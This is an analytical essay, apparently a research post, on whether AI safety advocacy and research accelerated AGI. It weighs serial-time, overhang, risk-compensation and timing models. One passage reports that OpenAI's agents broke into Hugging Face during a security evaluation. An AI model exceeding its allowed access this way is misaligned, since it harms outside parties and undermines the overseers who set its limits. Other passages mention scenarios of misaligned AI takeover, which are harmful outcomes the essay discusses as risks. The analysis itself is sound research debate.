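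The institute therefore supplied the meeting place and some of the contacts, but it did not give the founders the idea. Legg had been writing about machine superintelligence for years, and had warned Yudkowsky that someone else would build AGI before anybody solved Friendliness. Nobody knows how long DeepMind would have taken to find another investor. It could have taken a long time, because AGI was an eccentric thing to fund in 2010, but Hassabis was a persuasive founder who had already had a successful career in video games and neuroscience.

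Warnings about AI played a clearer role in the founding of OpenAI, because the founders wrote it down. Early in 2015, Altman published two blog posts that described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, among others, for reading drafts. In a May email to Elon Musk, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google by then owned DeepMind, which the Singularity Summit had helped to fund, so DeepMind became a reason to found OpenAI.

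Musk shared this worry and gave OpenAI $38 million during its first years. He later accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) quotes him telling the court that they had used his "essentially free funding" to create an $800 billion company. The jury decided on 18 May that he had sued too late (*Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), so it did not have to decide whether the founders' concern about safety had been sincere.

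People worried about AI risk kept funding OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, not much less than Musk's total, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He later agreed that faster AI leaves less time to prepare, other things being equal. But he said the grant was largely a way to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he did not accept that OpenAI had been bad for the world.

Some people on LessWrong have made a similar defence of the whole history. They had expected AGI to come from a hedge fund or an ordinary technology company with no interest in the danger, and they would rather have DeepMind and OpenAI in the lead. They accept that the warnings helped create the leading companies but argue that the result was an improvement. Their argument holds only if those companies largely replaced less careful ones. If DeepMind and OpenAI mostly added competition, as Altman's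 email about Google suggests OpenAI was meant to, the warnings made the field faster as well as more concerned about safety.

Google would have pursued AI anyway. In 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, for reasons unrelated to AGI or safety. But it was OpenAI that trained transformers on huge amounts of text, made them steadily larger and released one to the public. Christiano has pointed out that the researcher behind the training on text was not working on alignment. That researcher did work at OpenAI, though, which might not have existed if its founders had never read about the dangers of superintelligence.

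Altman did not say how many months sooner he thought AGI would arrive because of Yudkowsky, and the court case did not address the question. If OpenAI made the whole field 10% faster during the seven years between its founding and the release of ChatGPT, it brought AGI forward by more than eight months, over twice the commenter's highest figure for ChatGPT. A 2% speedup would have brought it forward by about seven weeks. No one can rerun those years without OpenAI to find out which figure is closer to the truth, but even the lower one is many times Christiano's estimate of a few days for his own part in developing RLHF.

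## Safety progress against lost time

Many safety researchers accept that their work also makes AI more capable, but argue that it advances safety more. On that view, a project that brings AGI forward by a week is worthwhile if it produces more safety progress than researchers would have made in that week. This is probably correct for some projects. But the argument relies on all safety research being interchangeable, and some of it may need years that can't be recovered once lost.

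### Differential technological development

Bostrom named the principle behind this defence "differential technological development" in 2002. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. Michael Nielsen quotes the original passage in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). Bostrom thought people probably couldn't stop a technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but could influence how fast each technology arrived, and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, he wanted vaccines, sensors and protective equipment to come early and biological weapons to come as late as possible.

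Nielsen doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies to speed up. A missile shield protects a country, but it may also make the country more willing to strike first, since it has less to fear from retaliation. A brain-computer interface might help people keep up with AI, or help companies and governments control people. Bostrom recommended surveillance technology, which many people regard as a tool of tyranny. When Nielsen discussed such cases with thoughtful and well-informed people, they often said the answer was obvious but disagreed about what it was.

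Nielsen's most awkward example is AI itself. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote, because it could help with other dangers, and Nielsen suspects few people would put it there today. He wonders whether the classification just follows people's current worries, which in 2002 were more often about nanotechnology. He recommends re-examining each case regularly and getting independent opinions from different kinds of people. That is sensible advice for an AI company, where the staff who classify a project as safety research may own shares that rise in value if the project improves the product.

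### What the defence has to show

Even if everyone agrees that a project contributes to both safety and capabilities, it is hard to say which it advances more, because they have no common unit. A better test measures each against its own rate of progress. Suppose that

- the project adds *s* units of safety and *c* units of capabilities,
- other safety researchers produce *a* units of safety a year,
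- the whole field produces *b* units of capabilities a year.

The project then brings AGI forward by *c*/*b* years, in which other researchers would have produced *ac*/*b* units of safety. It helps overall if

*s* > *ac*/*b*

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 5, a project that adds one unit of each loses only 0.4 units of safety through lost time, so it is well worth doing. The slower other people's safety research is, the less safety progress is lost with each lost year. This is the strongest argument in defence of such projects. A commenter on Conjecture's 2023 post reached a similar conclusion, estimating that the harm from speeding up capabilities was typically 1–10% of the value of the safety work. The commenter thought 1% was nearer the truth, partly because better chips and experience with products also bring AGI closer.

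The test works only if any year of safety research can substitute for any other.

### Soares's model of serial time

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, challenged that assumption in 2022. He thought most research that people defended this way did more harm than good, because it used up serial time, the calendar time that research needs however many people work on it. A thousand people can test a thousand times as many chatbot answers as one person. But if a theory depends on ten ideas, each building on the one before, hiring more people may not produce the tenth much sooner.

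He illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years form four strands that each take 25 years and can't be sped up.

If AGI is 26 years away, 40 researchers can finish everything with a year to spare, with four of them working on the strands and 36 on the rest. Now suppose that a new project would complete all 900 parallel years without using any of the researchers' time, but would bring AGI forward by two years. The project would do nine-tenths of the work and use up only a thirteenth of the time, but it would prevent the researchers from finishing. AGI would arrive in 24 years, when every strand would still be a year short, and adding researchers would not speed up the strands.

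Soares thought theoretical work was the most likely to be serial, especially finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. His examples were Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thought needed somebody to go away for years and rethink the basics. He also thought that fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts, which a new generation has to replace. If alignment needs three rounds of this, a huge effort in the last five years before AGI will not be enough. Observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among many people.

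He therefore felt more positive about agent foundations, MIRI's theoretical programme, even where it might improve AI capabilities somewhat. He admitted that unusual research, if it brings AGI forward at all, may bring it forward a lot, since nobody else is close to the same discovery. This exception favours MIRI, which he ran. Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted in 2016 that the programme would be crucial, and if they were right, giving it more time would achieve little.

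The bargain is fatal in Soares's example because the strands need almost all the available time. With different numbers, the same bargain is excellent:

| Years until AGI | Researchers | Does the project go ahead? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 40 | No | Finished with a year to spare |
| 24 (was 26) | Any number | Yes | Each strand is a year short |
| 40 | 20 | No | 200 person-years short |
| 38 (was 40) | 20 | Yes | Finished with 13 years to spare |

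Losing two years is less decisive because nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive at any time from 10 to 40 years from now. The chance of having 25 years is then 50%, and losing two years reduces it to about 43%. If researchers also had a 60% chance of finishing the parallel work in time, independently of the strands, their overall chance of success would be 30%. A project that completed the parallel work but lost two years would raise that to about 43%. The project would be a mistake only if the researchers were already more than about 87% likely to finish the parallel work themselves.

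Real projects do much less than nine-tenths of the work, but they also usually lose much less than two years. With the same spread of dates, losing two weeks lowers the chance of finishing the strands by a little over a tenth of a percentage point, so Soares's model does not show that every small acceleration is fatal. The model does show why a researcher should ask which part of the work is delaying the rest, since even a lot of progress elsewhere may be worth very little.

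### Yudkowsky's question about economic growth

Yudkowsky (2013) anticipated Soares's argument in a June post, *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* He thought the most likely obstacle to Friendly AI was the number of research steps that must be done in sequence. He expected unfriendly AI to be easier to assemble from many separate pieces of work, and to gain more from raw computing power. Faster economic growth would therefore help unfriendly AI more, and he wished he lived in a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 instead of 2035.

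Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a good person should avoid chances to speed up the world economy. He wasn't recommending that anyone try to slow it down, since he thought they would have very little effect and might do harm. In the same post, a year after Karnofsky's critique, he called it "cheap and meaningless" to invent remote scenarios in which something achieves the opposite of its purpose, and gave worries about MIRI as an example. But his own question was about something widely regarded as good that might bring disaster closer, and he thought it deserved an answer.

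In the comments, Wei Dai worked through an example. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and each year the world does 10 units towards unfriendly AI and one towards Friendly AI. With no economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If growth increases both kinds of work by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. Either way, people have done only 100 of the 2,000 units needed for Friendly AI by then, but growth removes about 65 years in which something else might have changed, such as the share of researchers who work on safety.

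The researcher Katja Grace thought growth had the opposite effect on serial work from the one Yudkowsky described. In *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013), she pointed out that if the population stays the same, growth means that each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise do side by side, each starting from scratch, so it is as if the researcher had more time. This is a good objection if growth makes people think and learn faster, but a weak one if it mainly gives them faster computers.

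Christiano objected that the argument depended on a long list of claims. For instance, Friendly AI had to depend mainly on a theory of stable goals, that theory had to be difficult mainly because of its serial depth, and a 1% boost to the economy had to noticeably change how parallel AI research was. He listed five such claims, thought none deserved a probability above one half, and put the probability that all five were true below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that you can make almost anything, including the moon landings, look improbable by listing enough steps and leaving out the alternatives. He was right about the general danger, but Christiano's doubts about the individual steps still needed answers.

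### Objections to the serial model

One reader of Soares's post noticed that nearly all his examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential. The reader argued that engineering is much less so, citing the rapid progress of technology in wartime. A defender of Soares answered that a large engineering effort works once somebody knows what to build, but nobody knows, even in principle, what aligning an AGI would involve. Anthropic's training of Claude by trial and error supports the reader up to a point, but nobody has shown that such methods will align a superintelligent model, which is the problem Soares had in mind.

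Another objection is that researchers cannot begin some safety work until more capable systems exist. A commenter gave the example of computer vision, where people can mostly make sense of the visual patterns that large networks trained on photographs learn to detect, but not those learned by small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Someone trying to learn how to interpret networks would have made little progress with the small ones. If a strand of research can start only when a certain kind of AI exists, creating that AI two years sooner adds serial time for that research, as long as it brings AGI forward by less than two years.

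Soares had anticipated a version of this argument, in which an imagined capabilities researcher says that more people will work on alignment, and take it more seriously, once there is a dangerous AI to study. Soares replied that many more researchers would join but they would have very few years to work. He expected several groups to make the same discoveries at about the same time, important results to leak or appear in public, and enthusiastic people to persuade themselves that it was fine to carry on.

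A third commenter asked whether capabilities research has serial strands too. If it does, AGI arrives when the slowest of those strands finishes, and only progress on that strand brings it forward. A safety team could then contribute a lot to the parallel part of capabilities research without making AGI arrive any sooner. The commenter guessed that Soares thought there were few serial steps left before AGI. Progress since then has come largely from larger training runs and more reinforcement learning, so that view looks reasonable, though chip factories and power stations also take years to build, regardless of demand.

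### The overhang argument

In his defence of working on RLHF, Christiano also argued that holding AI back now makes it advance faster later. If researchers avoid a method that would make models more useful, people will underestimate AI for longer. This creates an overhang, a gap between what people could do with existing technology and what they have done. Chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, and capabilities jump when somebody finally uses the method. Conjecture also quotes the safety researcher Rohin Shah, who worried that a slowdown would let improvements in computing power and algorithms pile up and make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over.

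In the comments on Conjecture's post, Christiano gave a numerical example. Suppose some research makes AI look a year more advanced today than it otherwise would. AGI might then arrive only half a year sooner, because raising money, improving chips and training new researchers also take time. The world would lose a year of the early period and gain half a year in the later one. If a later year is worth twice as much as an early one, the loss and the gain cancel out.

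More generally, let *r* be the share of the lost time that comes back later and *v* the value of a later year compared with an early one. The acceleration does no harm on balance if

*rv* ≥ 1

If only a fifth of the time comes back, a later year must be worth five early ones.

Christiano thought *v* was well above 1, since companies and governments spend more on safety as the danger gets closer, and researchers can then study the systems they are worried about. He guessed that most of the safety community's work was less than a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe, though he allowed that the average difference might be smaller. He thought the world would have been better off if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010. He also thought faster progress had probably become harmful around the time GPT-3 actually appeared, and that it was still harmful in 2023, though the overhang made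 it less bad than it looked.

Work that depends on serial time still suffers under his calculation. A strand of theory that takes 25 years needs all 25, no matter when they come, and in his example the total time still shrinks by half a year. But his calculation does lower the estimated loss, because research would have to make AI look four years more advanced to cause the two-year loss in Soares's example.

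Conjecture answered that there is no clear difference between closing an overhang and discovering a new capability. A method found earlier goes into every later model and so leads to further progress. Conjecture also compared each advance to rolling a die that becomes more heavily loaded against humanity every time, because nobody knows which capabilities are safe in which models. A commenter objected that Conjecture had not refuted Christiano's argument that part of the lost time is recovered. The commenter added that Christiano had never denied that closing an overhang speeds up AI.

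A commenter who worked at OpenAI suggested that closing an overhang is clearly good when somebody would almost certainly close it eventually and closing it early would not lead to extra investment or new discoveries. ChatGPT probably fails the second condition, because it attracted money and competition. In Christiano's terms, it probably made *r* smaller. Progress has not slowed since then, but that is weak evidence about *r*, because progress over the last few years might have been even faster without ChatGPT.

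There is better evidence that *v* is above 1. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The increase sped up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. So at least one company put more research effort into safety as the danger became obvious. But the researchers have to do something useful in the time left, and the value of a later year also depends on how many later years there will be.

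### When AI does the research

Soares counted serial time in human years. An AI that worked ten times as fast as a person could in principle finish a 25-year strand in two and a half years. Grace's point about growth would then matter much more, because each researcher, human or artificial, could complete many more steps in a calendar year.

But AI also speeds up capabilities research. If it doubles the pace, an AGI that was 26 years away arrives in 13. Safety researchers can then finish a 25-year strand in time only if AI speeds it up by a factor of at least 1.9. If AI accelerates capabilities research more than it accelerates the slowest part of safety research, serial time runs out faster than before, even if the total amount of safety research rises enormously.

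METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks using the company's internal data before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

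METR's separate tests of public models also show rapid improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR rates each task by how long people take to do it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially in the November update. If that doubling continued, a model that could do one day's work would reach Soares's five-year pieces in about three and a half years and his 25-year strands in a little over four, assuming 250 working days a year.

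That extrapolation may greatly overstate AI's usefulness to researchers. METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, and real research is messier. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than METR's trend implies, and that the gap is widening. At OpenAI, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

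How AI affects the balance between safety and capabilities depends on which kinds of research it does well. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and much of mathematics. It is harder to apply to work whose success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction or much of theoretical safety research.

Models have done badly so far on tests that call for this sort of judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers at Anthropic built a benchmark, *TASTE*, from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals to test whether models preferred the same proposals as experienced safety researchers. The models did worse than human researchers, who agreed with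 the benchmark an estimated 77% of the time.

A reader of *TASTE* pointed out a problem with that comparison. The human researchers had discussed and revised their judgements, which the models could not do, and before the discussion the researchers' agreement was no better than chance. This weakens the finding as evidence that AI has poor judgement. The low initial agreement is also worrying, because if experienced researchers cannot agree on which safety projects are promising without discussing them, it will be difficult to train an AI to choose well or to tell whether it has chosen well.

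Together, these results suggest that AI is currently speeding up capabilities research more than conceptual work on safety. They come from different models and tests, so they do not show how large the gap is. Much safety research is experimental too, and should benefit from AI that can write code and monitor training runs.

The gap could also reverse. Capabilities research needs large experiments, which take time on scarce chips however clever the researcher is, while theory needs mostly thought. *TastyBench*, which tries to measure how well models choose experiments, argues that a model with good judgement can learn more from less computing power. It cites a forecast that limited hardware and slow experiments would soon cause sharply diminishing returns in automated AI research unless AI became better at choosing experiments. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubling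 at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of this view, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow things down later. If that happens, and if AI becomes good at conceptual work, the strands of research that Soares thought nobody could hurry might speed up the most.

Some safety researchers want to bring this about deliberately. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny have proposed speeding up the skills that AI needs for alignment research, including reasoning about messy conceptual questions, relative to more dangerous ones. This is differential technological development applied to the abilities of a single model. A critic replied that better reasoning about such questions would probably speed up capabilities research too. The critic's example was chain-of-thought prompting, which had looked like a harmless way to get better answers before companies built it into their training.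 The critic also thought it better to work on alignment directly, because an AI would have to be trustworthy before anyone could safely leave alignment to it.

There may be little time to find out who is right. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the forecasters of the AI Futures Project now expect an AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz puts the chance of this somewhat below 50%. If the forecasters are right and that AI quickly leads to AGI, human researchers cannot finish a 25-year strand of research, and a few weeks more or less make no difference to it. Those weeks could still matter a lot for testing models and securing them against theft. Christiano, who in 2023 valued the last years most, now thinks that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until alignment and security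 are in much better shape.

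## Whether earlier AI raises total risk

An organisation that brings AGI forward by accident could lower the total risk of extinction, though people who argue about how much safety research speeds up AI mostly agree that a speed-up is bad. Until AGI arrives, humanity faces nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and whatever else people invent, and an aligned AI might help to end those dangers. If the speed-up did lower the total risk, then *d*, the term for the risk that acceleration adds in the formula for Karnofsky's condition, would be negative.

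### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk comes from being in a particular condition, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, such as a world with superintelligent AI, and it doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. Delay therefore always adds state risk, but it lowers a step risk only if people use the time to prepare.

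The order in which dangerous technologies arrive matters too, as Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2003. His example was advanced nanotechnology, which people might use in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence that comes first and goes well could deal with the dangers of nanotechnology. He concluded that the safest course seemed to be to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

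If nanotechnology and AI each carry a 10% risk, facing both gives a total risk of 19%. Developing AI first cuts the total to 10%, because a successful AI would remove the nanotechnology risk. But hurrying AI leaves less time for alignment research, and if that pushes the AI risk above 19%, humanity would do better to face nanotechnology first. By 2014 Bostrom was less keen on speed. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes on his book, he judged the state risks of a world without AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI, and this was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

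### GiveWell's model

GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015) tries to quantify the question using data from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, organised by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, with 5 percentage points of that from AI.

The model spreads the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.16 points a year. It assumes that a safe advanced AI would make all the other risks negligible, so humanity avoids about 0.16 points of other risk if AI arrives a year sooner. A rise in AI risk from 5% to about 5.16% would cancel that benefit. For a five-year speed-up, AI risk would have to rise to about 5.8%.

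The model doesn't estimate how much AI risk would rise. As an illustration, the researcher supposed that 20 more years of preparation would halve it, from 5% to 2.5%. Each lost year would then add an average of 0.125 percentage points, which is less than 0.16, so faster AI would make humanity slightly safer. But if 15 years of preparation were enough to halve the risk, each lost year would add 0.167 points, and faster AI would be slightly harmful.

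The result is even more sensitive to the ratio of AI risk to all other risks combined. If the ratio is one tenth, AI risk can rise by almost 12% of its original size before a one-year speed-up increases total risk, but if the ratio is ten, it can rise by only 0.12%. Brian Tomasik, commenting on the post, estimated the ratio at close to ten and concluded that speeding up AI was still inadvisable under the model.

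GiveWell had little confidence in the survey's figures and listed many weaknesses in the model. For instance, the model unrealistically spreads risk evenly over the century, but speeding up AI helps only against dangers that would otherwise have come before it. If AI is due in 2050 and nanotechnology in 2060, speeding up AI avoids none of the risk from nanotechnology. For the same reason, if AGI is five years away, even building it tomorrow would avoid only about 0.8 points of other risk at GiveWell's rate.

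### The 2022 paper

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) is much more in favour of delay. Its guess is that a superintelligent AI built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. Its figures for other dangers come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated the risk per century at about 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes combined, and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

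These state risks add up to about 0.003 percentage points a year, about 1/300 of the paper's estimate of the benefit from a year of alignment research. If they were the only dangers besides AI, humanity could wait a thousand years and accumulate a risk of only about 3%.

Future technologies are a much bigger worry. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers, apart from AI, combine to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. The paper's advice therefore depends on how much an extra year without superintelligence adds to the other risks. Delay lowers total risk if the year adds less than about one percentage point, and raises it if the year adds more. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is only 0.08 points a year, about a twelfth of that threshold, so on these figures delay lowers total risk. Delay would raise it only if nearly all of the danger from the other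 technologies fell within about eight years.

| Effect of AI arriving a year sooner | GiveWell's illustration | The 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Other risk avoided | 0.16 points | About 0.08 points |
| AI risk added | 0.125 points | About 1 point |

The two sets of figures differ by a factor of two on the other dangers and by a factor of eight on the value of a year of safety research. Much of the second gap comes from their different starting levels of risk, since research can't take many percentage points off a risk of 5%. Both sets are guesses. But anyone who defends a safety organisation by saying that the danger is large and research reduces it quickly should also accept that losing years of research adds a lot of risk.

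### A ten-year delay

Suppose all dangers other than AI together carry a risk of 0.1% a year. The chance that one of them ends humanity's prospects during a ten-year delay is then 1 − 0.999^10, or about one percentage point, so the delay lowers total risk only if it cuts AI risk by more than roughly that. The exact cut needed is a little smaller, because AI might have destroyed humanity anyway. If AI risk starts at 20%, it has to fall below 19.2%. If the other dangers carried 1% a year, AI risk would have to fall from 20% to below about 11.5%.

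The dispute over RLHF was about speeding up AGI by weeks or months. With other extinction risks at 0.1% a year, bringing AGI forward by a month avoids less than 0.01 percentage points of risk. If a year of alignment research lowers risk by one point, which is the guess in the 2022 paper, losing a month of it adds about 0.08 points, roughly ten times as much. A safety organisation that causes this much acceleration therefore can't easily justify it by the reduced risk from asteroids and pandemics.

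### When AI is also a state risk

All of these calculations assume that a successful AI ends the other dangers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that if advanced AI does nothing to reduce risks that build up in the background, faster growth makes extinction more likely in any given period. AI may also add to those risks. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a catastrophe in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't recover from a further shock. Such a danger grows with each year the technology is in use.

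The economist Li Gan models both kinds of risk in the last stretch of AI development in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In Gan's model, each month with a powerful AI system in use adds state risk, and each gain in capability adds step risk. Slowing down spreads the same gains over more months, so it adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. Delay lowers the total risk only if safety research is productive enough to make up for the added state risk.

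Gan starts from the AI Futures Project forecasters' estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe if a company goes through this period at full speed in 18 months. In one alternative, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original path. Because computing power quadruples every year in the model, a company that starts a year late can do the same capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. The risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from the company's services over five years. The 8% figure depends on an assumed productivity for safety research, which Gan points out nobody has measured.

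The case for speed is better for technology as a whole. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous level of technology, and that richer societies will give up more for safety. In a 2025 version, they find that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. They add an exception, in a passage reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth raises the risk from transitions if the danger grows more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. The 2024 argument is also about speeding up every field equally, including those that protect people, so it gives less support to an organisation that speeds up AI in particular.

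### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people already alive count. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares humanity to a patient who will die without a risky operation, and he rejects the comparison of launching superintelligence to Russian roulette.

His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy as long as

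(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. The table shows some of the delays that maximise life expectancy in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The percentages in the first column are proportions of the remaining risk.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
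|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, launching early is best when safety progress is either very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk, or very fast, because the work is soon done. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the chance that the AI kills everyone is still about 19%.

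That willingness to gamble comes from including individual deaths in the model. The average person has about a 2.5% chance each year of dying, mostly from age and disease, before seeing the benefits. Somebody who cared only about humanity's survival would leave those deaths out, since they don't end the species. With other existential risks at 0.1% a year and the same safety progress, that person should wait about 38 years, until AI risk is just under 1%.

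Bostrom also considers other values. Giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick can't wait. Someone who sees little value in living far beyond 70 should prefer a later launch. A medical breakthrough that slowed ageing without AGI could also justify waiting much longer, perhaps 50 years.

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system, so he would often hurry to that point and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This resembles Christiano's view that the last years are worth the most. Bostrom's plan also requires that somebody be able to pause at that point, and he notes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example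 by moving the work into military programmes.

### Whose interests count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want, including for humanity to continue. He thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also accuses Bostrom of promoting a reckless policy while still being able to say that it was only a calculation.

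Commenters on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the LessWrong copy of the paper, made similar complaints. One called its moral stance "deeply sociopathic" and said that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Another thought Bostrom had neglected outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using an obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever.

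Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the stance all things considered, but that it may be one part of a better view. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. His critic agreed but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. I think the critic is right, and Bostrom's model treats the two as the same. Bostrom had also planned to work out the best timing for reducing existential risk but set that aside, so his paper doesn't show that earlier AI would make extinction less likely.

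In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) supports acceleration largely because he expects it to bring faster medical progress and much greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. He observes that hardly anyone asks about the next few billion years when debating anything other than AI.

A developer who thinks this way may launch at a level of risk that someone concerned with humanity's whole future would refuse. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Binder warned that spreading AI safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk.

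## How success in safety can add danger

Binder warns about developers who decide how much risk they will accept. When a safety method makes their next system less dangerous, they can keep the benefit, or they can build something more powerful or release it sooner, which economists call risk compensation. This can return the risk to its earlier level or raise it above that.

In the simplest version, a developer's yearly risk is the danger of each step forward in capability (its hazard) multiplied by the number of steps it takes in a year (its speed). At a hazard of 10% and one step a year, the risk is 10%. If safety research cuts the hazard to 6% and the developer then speeds up by half, the risk falls to 9%, but if the developer doubles its speed, the risk rises to 12%. Any increase in speed of more than two-thirds leaves the yearly risk higher than it was before the research.

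This counts risk per year. But the danger here comes with each step, so moving faster adds to the total risk only if it makes each step more dangerous, for instance by leaving less time for testing.

Studies of risk compensation outside AI have found effects of different sizes. *Notes on risk compensation*, an EA Forum essay, cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The evidence is especially strong for NASCAR races, where a little extra speed can win, but many studies in other areas found little or no effect. The essay argues that the effect must still exist to some degree, because people would obviously drive more carefully if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests.

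### One company with no rivals

The essay also gives a model with a single company, which shows that safety work can backfire even without a race. Other people do an amount *S* of safety work, and the company then chooses how capable an AI to release. At capability *C*, the chance that the AI does not cause an existential catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*). If all goes well, the AI is worth *C* to the company. The number *k* is how much the company prefers a world without the AI to a catastrophe. The company therefore maximises

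(*C* + *k*) × e^(−*C*/*S*)

and its best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or no AI at all if *S* is smaller than *k*. In effect, safety work makes capability cheaper, and the company buys more of it. The table sets *k* at 1.

| Safety work *S* | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
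| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

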